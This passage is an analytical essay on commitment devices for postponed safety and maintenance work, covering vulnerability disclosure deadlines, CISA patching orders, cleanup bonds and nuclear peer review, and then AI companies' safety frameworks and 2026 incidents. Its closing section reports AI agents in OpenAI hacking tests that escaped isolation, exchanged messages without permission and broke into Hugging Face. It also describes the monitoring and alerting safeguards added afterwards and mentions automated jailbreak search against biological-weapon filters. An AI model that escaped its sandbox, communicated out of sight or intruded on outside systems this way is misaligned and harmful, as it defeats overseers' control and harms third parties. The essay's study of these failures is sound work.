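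A 2020 analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had used is less favorable to disclosure deadlines. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, the security firm Kenna and the Cyentia Institute found that publishing attack code before a fix was ready gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry. But because the analysis covers only flaws that were attacked, it leaves out any that companies fixed in time under threat of publication. If disclosure deadlines work, most of their benefit comes from those fixes, made before the deadline expires.

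Project Zero has also heard that some companies respond to its deadlines by fixing the bugs it reports first and leaving bugs reported by others, which have no deadline, for later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this. Part of the measured gain may therefore have come from delaying other repairs.

The length of a disclosure deadline may hardly matter when volunteers fix the flaws. GNOME (2026), a project that produces free desktop software, found that its maintainers usually fixed a reported flaw within one to three weeks or not at all. The flaws they ignored stayed secret for 90 days, after which other contributors sometimes fixed them. GNOME cut the deadline to 30 days for flaws reported from August 1, 2026.

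### Dated patching orders

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's computers, can give civilian federal agencies binding orders. In November 2021, it announced Directive 22-01, which created a list of flaws that attackers were already using and set a deadline for agencies to fix each one (CISA, 2021). According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, agencies initially had six months to fix flaws with identification numbers from before 2021 and two weeks to fix newer ones.

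The directive largely settles whether a repair is due. At Texas City and Davis-Besse, managers could always claim that a rule did not quite apply or that the repair could wait. An agency with a listed flaw on its network has a deadline for fixing it, and others can check the agency against a public list. The penalty for missing the deadline is weak, however. CISA can demand reports and embarrass an agency's leaders, but it can't fine the agency.

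CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. This suggests that ordering agencies to fix flaws helps, but the listed flaws are also the most alarming, so agencies might have hurried to fix them anyway. Companies, for which the list is only advice, offer a rough comparison. The median fix in Verizon's study took 43 days, while CISA usually gave agencies two or three weeks. A fair test would compare how quickly agencies and similar companies fixed the same flaws, before and after each one went on the list.

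### Money set aside in advance

Closing a nuclear plant or a mine costs a lot of money just as the site stops earning any. Governments therefore make the owner put up the money earlier. This deals with Shavell's judgment-proof problem, because the money is there even if the company is bankrupt, and it does not rely on the owner's patience.

The NRC requires owners of American nuclear plants to show that they will have enough money to dismantle their reactors, and most have paid into a trust outside their own control. Several plants have used such funds to complete the work, including Maine Yankee, which finished in 2005. But owners have up to 60 years after shutdown to finish, so the funds remove lack of money as an excuse for deferral without putting pressure on owners to start.

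The fund can turn out to be too small. The NRC sets the minimum with a formula, and in 2012 the audit office of the US Congress warned that the formula might underestimate the cost. Investment losses can also leave a fund short, as the NRC found at about two dozen reactors after the 2008 financial crisis. The NRC has repeatedly given owners exemptions that let them spend decommissioning money on looking after used fuel.

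Mining companies usually provide a reclamation bond, a guarantee that pays for restoring the land if the company fails to. American coal companies have needed one since 1977. They get it back in stages as they finish the work, so a company that delays keeps its money or credit tied up. This gives bonds an advantage over decommissioning funds, because the company gains by finishing early.

The best evidence that bonds work comes from oil wells. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their output fell. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Part of the gain therefore came from driving out careless companies, as Shavell's analysis of minimum assets predicts.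 Mines are larger than wells and leave different damage, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

Bonds fail when the company itself holds the money it would forfeit. Several states let large coal companies "self-bond", an arrangement with a checkable condition and a stated cost, but backed only by the company's promise to pay out of its own assets. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had $411 million in self-bonds outstanding in Wyoming, and the state agreed to accept a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the total.

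After the Champlain Towers collapse, Florida made condominium associations save for structural repairs. Owners could previously vote each year to skip these contributions, but a 2022 law ended that option for items such as roofs and load-bearing walls, for budgets adopted from the end of 2024. In 2025 legislators loosened the rules by giving associations more time for the required studies, letting them use loans or credit lines instead of savings, and letting them pause contributions for up to two years after an inspection to pay for repairs.

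It is too early to say whether the law has improved the condition of Florida's buildings. The law leaves much of the day-to-day enforcement to association boards, which have to collect the money from the neighbors who elect them. A nuclear trust fund is better protected because the plant's owner can't spend the money by winning a vote.

### Peer review and insurance in nuclear power

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site roughly every two years, watch people work and give the plant a grade. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

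Reactor owners have a reason to be strict with each other. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and federal law makes every owner contribute if the damages exceed the first layer of insurance. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this shared danger. Visiting engineers also know what to look for, while many outside auditors see only the paperwork.

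American reactors produced less than 60% of their possible output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. They also have far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was tightening its own oversight over the same period. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) attributes a 10% rise in operating performance to the sale and deregulation of plants. INPO reviewed every American reactor, so researchers have no comparison group.

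INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut the plant down in 1987, after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the directors of the company, and the company's top executives soon left. The letter had an effect once the regulator had closed the plant, which suggests that peer pressure works best when a stronger authority backs it. INPO's teams also visited Davis-Besse before 2002, but the corrosion there still went undiscovered.

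### Error budgets

Some software companies halt new releases when a service fails too often. They choose a target, such as working properly 99.9% of the time, which allows about 40 minutes of failure over four weeks. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. Once the service has used it up, programmers have to stop adding features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. The sample policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), by engineers at Google, still permits urgent repairs and security fixes during a halt.

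The device addresses the capability trap well because it moves people from production to maintenance when the system starts to deteriorate. It also lets people settle when to make that shift before they face the pressure of a particular launch. However, the evidence for it is mostly descriptions by engineers who use it, without comparisons between similar teams. The same company sets the target, measures the failures and decides whether to enforce the freeze, so its executives can make an exception for an important launch.

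An error budget also covers only failures that users notice. Illuminate's forgotten login would not have counted against it until the websites went down. At Microsoft, an error budget could have made matters worse, because replacing the signing keys had caused an outage and managers protecting their 40 minutes would have had another reason to leave the old key in place. Microsoft later tied executives' pay to security, which covers more than outages, but this too depends on the company's own board.

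### The evidence ranked

The table starts with devices that have a measured effect, followed by those supported mainly by plausible reasoning. Self-set deadlines are last because they showed no benefit in experiments.

| Device | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers' deposits | Randomized trial: 3 more people in 100 passed the test at six months | 11% signed, and two-thirds of them failed |
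| Cleanup bonds | Measured improvement among small Texas oil and gas producers; no equally strong study of mines | Self-bonds that coal companies could not honor |
| Disclosure deadlines | Faster fixes after disclosure in Arora and colleagues' data; high fix rates in Google's own records | Overdue flaws in Google's own products |
| Dated patching orders | Faster fixes for listed flaws, by CISA's own count | No fines for agencies that miss a date |
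| Nuclear peer review tied to insurance | Decades of better plant performance, with several possible causes | Years of criticism without effect at Peach Bottom |
| Decommissioning funds | Plants dismantled with the money; no evidence that work starts sooner | Low estimates, and exemptions for other spending |
| Florida's building reserves | None yet on the condition of buildings | Looser rules three years after the law passed |
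| Error budgets | Accounts by engineers who use them | Executives can override the freeze |
| Self-set deadlines | Retracted experiment; no effect in the replication | About half of the documents never handed in |

The devices are ranked by the quality of the evidence, not by how large an effect they would have in a company. The participants in the top-ranked trial were fighting an addiction, and none of the studies measured whether a device prevented a rare catastrophe. A patching order with a deadline is probably a closer model for most assurance work than a smoker's deposit, although the evidence for it is weaker.

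### Why devices get undone

The people who must pay for a commitment know who they are and can organize against it, while the people it protects usually don't know they are in danger. A 2008 Florida law required regular engineering reports on condominium buildings, but the state repealed it two years later after complaints that the reports were too expensive. The 2025 changes followed protests from owners who faced sharply higher monthly fees. Many could not easily afford the increase, which made it hard for legislators to refuse.

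Waivers can weaken a device without any change in the law. In the accounts example, a deposit of 25 is just enough to make the manager act, but if she thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the insurer will grant a waiver, the expected loss is too small and she waits. A deposit of 50 would still work with a 54% chance of a waiver. Someone who expects exceptions should set the penalty well above the minimum. Each exception also gives the next applicant a precedent, as happened with the space shuttle's seals.

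Project Zero limits this problem by publishing its exceptions, of which there were 10 in 2,103 cases. It grants 14-day extensions more often, but on fixed terms. A threat is also more believable when the enforcer loses little by carrying it out. Project Zero loses very little when it publishes a flaw in somebody else's product, whereas the NRC had to consider the power supply at Davis-Besse.

This also helps to explain why bonds tend to be too small. The operator usually knows more than the regulator about what cleanup will cost, and has a reason to underestimate it. Once a company is in financial trouble, demanding a larger bond may bankrupt it and leave the state to clean up the mine, so regulators have a motive to accept less and hope that prices recover. They can avoid much of this by collecting the full amount before digging starts, when the public loses far less if they refuse a permit.

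A commitment device can also lapse because nobody is left to run it. One person had tracked GNOME's security reports and enforced its deadlines since 2020. That person announced the 30-day deadline along with plans to stop accepting new reports on November 1, 2026, and nobody had yet taken over.

### When rigid commitments force useless work

People who commit today can't take account of what they will learn next year. Hyndman and Bisin point out that a deadline reduces the option value of waiting, which can be considerable when tools are improving.

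Federal patching rules based deadlines for internet-facing systems on a severity score, which measures how much damage a flaw could do but not whether attackers are using it. Suppose an agency can fix 10 flaws a week and has 40 with a critical score, 4 of which attackers are using. If it fixes the flaws in random order, those four wait an average of about two weeks, though the agency could fix them all in two days by starting with them. A one-month deadline for all 40 gives it no reason to do so.

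CISA also had separate deadlines for flaws on its list, and in June 2026 it merged the two systems. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the new Directive 26-04 tells agencies to patch by real-world risk. The deadline now depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. *US CISA Changes Vulnerability Management Rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that agencies must fix the most dangerous combinations in three days, weekends included, and others in 14 or 60 days or at the next upgrade. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the system fully, so there are no results yet.

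The old deadlines had also become too slow for the worst flaws. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites figures from the security company Checkmarx that put the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers at 840 days in 2018 and under two days now. Heaton is a consultant who sells advice on the subject, and such figures depend heavily on which flaws a company counts. If they are even roughly right, an agency could meet a two-week deadline and still patch a flaw after attackers had started using it.

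AI has raised similar doubts about disclosure deadlines. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if attackers don't find it during that time. Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for open-source software, wrote in April 2026 of being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with an AI model, and to stop keeping such reports secret. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet name servers seemed to agree. GNOME chose a 30-day deadline as a compromise because it considered immediate publication too harsh on maintainers, who might feel forced to drop everything.

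Rules are sometimes loosened for good reasons, not because the party they bind got its way. Florida's two-year pause is sensible because repairing a cracked beam now matters more than saving for a future roof. Who changed the rule, and when, is a more useful test. CISA rewrote its deadlines for every agency at once and made them stricter for the most dangerous flaws, whereas FirstEnergy asked for a later date for its own reactor a few weeks before the inspection was due.

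## What AI companies' own documents show about postponed safety work

No frontier AI company publishes a list of the safety work it has put off. Outsiders have to infer it from safety frameworks, the reports companies release with new models, any dated goals companies set, and scorecards by outside groups. Comparing two versions of a document can show that a promise or date changed, but seldom why. Companies also choose what to publish, so a missing test result may mean that the company didn't run the test or only that it didn't release the result.

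Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online and logs the changes, so a reader can follow one promise over three years. This also makes its retreats easier to find than those of companies that promised less or kept no log.

### A promise not to train or deploy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

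Anthropic's policy was a commitment device with a severe penalty. If the company fell behind on safeguards, it would have to stop its main business. But Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, and its board could rewrite the policy.

In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several small lapses from the policy's first year. It finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal and extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. The three-day delay was a trivial case of deferral. Anthropic then changed its mind about the limit for a plausible reason, but the change also meant that a much longer gap between evaluations would no longer count as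 late.

In May 2025, Anthropic reduced the work its policy required by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into use the same month, so it narrowed the standard just as the company had to meet it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time that the company might also have dropped an early promise about ASL-4, the next level. After Anthropic responded, Obsolete clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the company's website, did discuss the change.

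### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding and include, for the most capable models, security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic no longer promises to meet them regardless of what other developers do.

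It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Neither condition covers a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation where the race models predict the most danger.

Three new measures partly replace the old commitment. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In some cases, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version of that report and comment on it publicly. They can criticize Anthropic's reasoning but can't stop a release, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Illuminate's assessors also couldn't order repairs, but their findings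 stayed private.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The table compares version 3.0 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing outside the two situations | No commitment | No commitment, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due to AI |
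| Threshold for novel weapons | Significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with experts | Ability to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Mandatory outside review | Heavily redacted reports on models past the AI research threshold | The same, and whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
| Choice of reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting its board and the Trust | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
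| Readers of the unredacted report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps oversee the company, has new powers that strengthen the outside review. However, the new weapons threshold looks harder to reach than the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic gave up a promise about future safeguards but did not weaken protections already in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, makes this point even though its writers' first reaction was rather negative.

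### The roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated record of changes to the roadmap, and its *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording and target dates for seven finished or abandoned pieces of work.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| List the parts and costs of an isolated research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
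| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as met on July 8 |
| Check systematically that training and behavior match Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly done |
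| Find ways around safeguards better than outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's published description of how its Claude models should behave.

The last goal in the table is assurance work that a company did early, without an accident or an inspector prompting it. Anthropic built an automated system to look for prompts that get past its biological weapons filters. It compared the system with the best entries from people who had competed for rewards, on eight questions and against three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

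Anthropic clearly deferred work on the isolated research environment. Ten days before the target date, it moved the date back by four and a half months, explaining that it wanted the same staff to work on general security first. The project was research into whether the company could work under extreme security, a problem with no ready solution. By its own account, Anthropic postponed it for other safety work, and it left the kind of record that Capita lacked. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have hired or reassigned people to do both. Anthropic also gave little attention to physical security in the finished prototype, although it had been part of the plan.

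Anthropic changed its mind about one part of the retired goal and left the other unfinished. It had checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and reasonably stopped checking routinely. It had also planned to test its safety arguments thoroughly, probably by trying its methods on deliberately misaligned models. It did some of this, but "not as extensively as we had intended", and the work no longer has a date. Anthropic had said it would try not to weaken goals merely because it couldn't carry them out.

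Anthropic met the literal terms of the data retention goal. It had promised to write a report and then either set a new goal or announce that it would not, and it chose the second. It said a major project on the subject was under way and that internal processes would keep the project moving. That may be true, but outsiders no longer have a date by which to check its progress.

The closest thing to a published backlog is the largest open goal in Anthropic's roadmap, which is to finish "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements across the company by July 1, 2027. Anthropic describes much of this as getting a large number of small things right, so the work seems to be known, accepted and mostly achievable. The company withholds parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and readers can't estimate the size of the safety debt from the public version.

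### Why the old commitment went

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity. He thinks the old policy worked well when it set an ambitious but reachable goal. It got departments with different priorities to cooperate on defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. He doubts Anthropic would have achieved as much without the policy.

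He thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. It focused attention on preventing theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and he worries that this led Anthropic to underinvest in ordinary security. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards only one part of a job. If he is right, an earlier safety commitment may have delayed some of the general security work on the roadmap.

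The higher levels of the old policy were harder to meet because they seemed to require defenses against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defenses in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore had little to work toward at those levels.

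The penalty also put pressure on the people measuring the models. If they concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the capabilities, though he did not think it had made unreasonable calls. Auditors in Gujarat faced a similar conflict when the plants they judged paid them. One remedy is to reduce the penalty, as Anthropic did, and another is to have someone else judge the models.

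Karnofsky's other main argument is that binding commitments aren't useful if only one company makes them. He thinks some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. The new policy similarly warns that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This fits the economic models of rivalry, in which a company does safety work when its competitors must do it too. But any company in the race could use the same argument, which depends on the belief that the world is safer with that company near the front. Anthropic has a strong financial interest in believing this about itself.

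In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would drop safety policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' safety policies, thinks the commitment failed because it applied only to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

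The timing gives the critics some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a lower threshold for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of misaligned behavior, not a pause, and Anthropic published such a report anyway. Its models had not yet reached the higher thresholds, and Karnofsky preferred to change the policy before they did, because abandoning it at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could scrap a commitment whenever it hurt them.

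Despite the tone of their dispute, neither Karnofsky nor his critics believe that any frontier AI company would stop or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. They disagree about whether it helps to admit this early. The company lacked defenses against states mainly because nobody knew how to provide them at the speed it wanted to work. But dropping the pause was a change of mind by the company that the rule restrained.

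### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

Nine months later, in a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The old policy had been written for this situation. Anthropic based the declaration on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The policy's mandatory outside review depends on a model meeting the threshold, so the filing did not clearly require that review.

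The filing is consistent with Karnofsky's expectation that honest assessments would become easier once they no longer triggered a shutdown. It is also consistent with the critics' view that Anthropic dropped the shutdown requirement shortly before it would have applied. The wording of the threshold had changed in the meantime, so nobody can say for certain what the old policy would have required.

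*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies need to slow AI development but that stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei describes the company's actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalize.

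The pause is evidence against the critics' strongest argument, that a company under commercial pressure will never voluntarily hold anything back. It is weaker evidence that the old commitment was unnecessary, because a company can end a voluntary pause when it chooses, and this one covers general release, while the old promise also covered training. As of December 2, Anthropic had not yet written the pause into its policy and still listed version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

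### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to governance. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

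| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

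One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answering raises a company's grade, since the survey supplies evidence and the index counts participation as one of its indicators.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and another that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

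Conditional promises could in theory restrain rival companies if each could see what the others were doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, which suggests why such promises may fail in practice. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But nobody has offered to go first, and their proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

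Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgment and on weights they chose. Their views matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic openly explains its change.

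Mistral, which finished last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models like its own. It said customers can adapt its models and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine them. Mistral also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Its reply is a fair objection to grading a model as if its developer controlled every use, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since an open developer could write one too.

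The index is a poor measure of deferral because a low grade may mean that a company postponed work, rejected it or did it without telling anyone. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. It also says it can't assess how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

One of its findings does concern the order of work. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Under Anthropic's retired roadmap goal, the company's responsible officer could, and usually would, let staff use a new model before the alignment audit was finished, provided that the audit followed within "a reasonable period of time". "Reasonable" is as open to argument as FASAB's "should have been". Both companies had planned to test late, so they were not behind by their own rules. But a model that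 writes code and runs experiments inside a company can do damage before any customer sees it.

### Late reports and disputed tests

In its best-known promise about safety resources, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in charge in May 2024 and said it would spread the work across the company. Because the pledge set no yearly amounts, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was behind when the team closed. OpenAI could set aside the computing power simply by deciding to, even though the research was not guaranteed to find a solution.

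The other cases come from Gallagher's article, which criticizes all the companies involved. xAI's case is the clearest example of deferral. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised governments that they would maintain safety frameworks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Other companies had already written frameworks, so it was clearly possible to do so.

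xAI's new framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. If xAI had always meant to exempt coding models, it deferred nothing. But an exception that a company announces only after a model has failed is hard to tell from a broken rule. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit.

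The dispute with Google is over whether its safety testing was late or only its report. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

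A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, users had the model for seven days before Google published its safety report. If Google's second answer is also right, it ran the tests on time and delayed only publishing the results. The delay was short, but during that week nobody outside Google could check the claim that the model was safe.

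In OpenAI's case, the dispute is over whether the safety work was required at all. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated as having high cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability.

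Two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the same framework and found no ambiguity. If they are right, OpenAI postponed safeguards that it had accepted. If OpenAI is right, the safeguards aren't required until it can take a measurement that it doesn't yet know how to make. That gives the company little reason to develop the measurement quickly, because having it could only add to its obligations. No independent body has the authority to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

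## What the security incidents of 2026 show about AI companies

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. Both companies published accounts that, unlike safety frameworks, include the dates employees saw warnings and what each company did next.

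### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report of August 26.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission | None reported |
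| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found it had been compromised | Rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
| July 7 | | Resumed hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | None until the next alert, on July 19 |
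| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | A security tool raised another alert | Stopped the tests, traced the breach to its own models and announced it |

The service outage got a much faster response than the earlier warnings, as Cyert and March's theory predicts. OpenAI repaired the service within two days, but agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

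The team in May and the responders in June had both seen agents using the service to pass messages, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published the same day, says "should have".

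### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring. OpenAI attributes the stronger safeguards both to the breach and to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, so it might have introduced some of them without the breach.

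| Safeguard | Before the breach | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning | Covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests | Required for tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Isolation of tests | No direct internet access, but a connection to a shared internal service | Stronger isolation, with two separate layers of network controls |
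| Response to alerts | A general plan for AI safety incidents | Staff are expected to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false |
| Security testing | Existing reviews and simulated attacks | More automated testing, partly still in development |
| Training against harmful behavior | Many methods already in development | Wider use, and new training aimed at the behavior seen in July |

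OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may overstate what the system would have caught in early July, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

OpenAI had therefore planned some of the training improvements before the breach, but it mentions no earlier plan to extend monitoring to these tests. By its own account, it had not put off work it already accepted was due. Its safety framework may suggest otherwise, because the safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute cover large-scale use inside the company. However, OpenAI had said those safeguards applied only to models that can work autonomously for long periods.

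Fortune quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, who argued that the model behind the breach clearly had that ability (Nolan, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI may have postponed safeguards that its framework already required. OpenAI could reply that a test isn't large-scale internal use. Other experts told Fortune that the model seemed to have reached the framework's "critical" level, which requires OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions.

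### Old records at Anthropic

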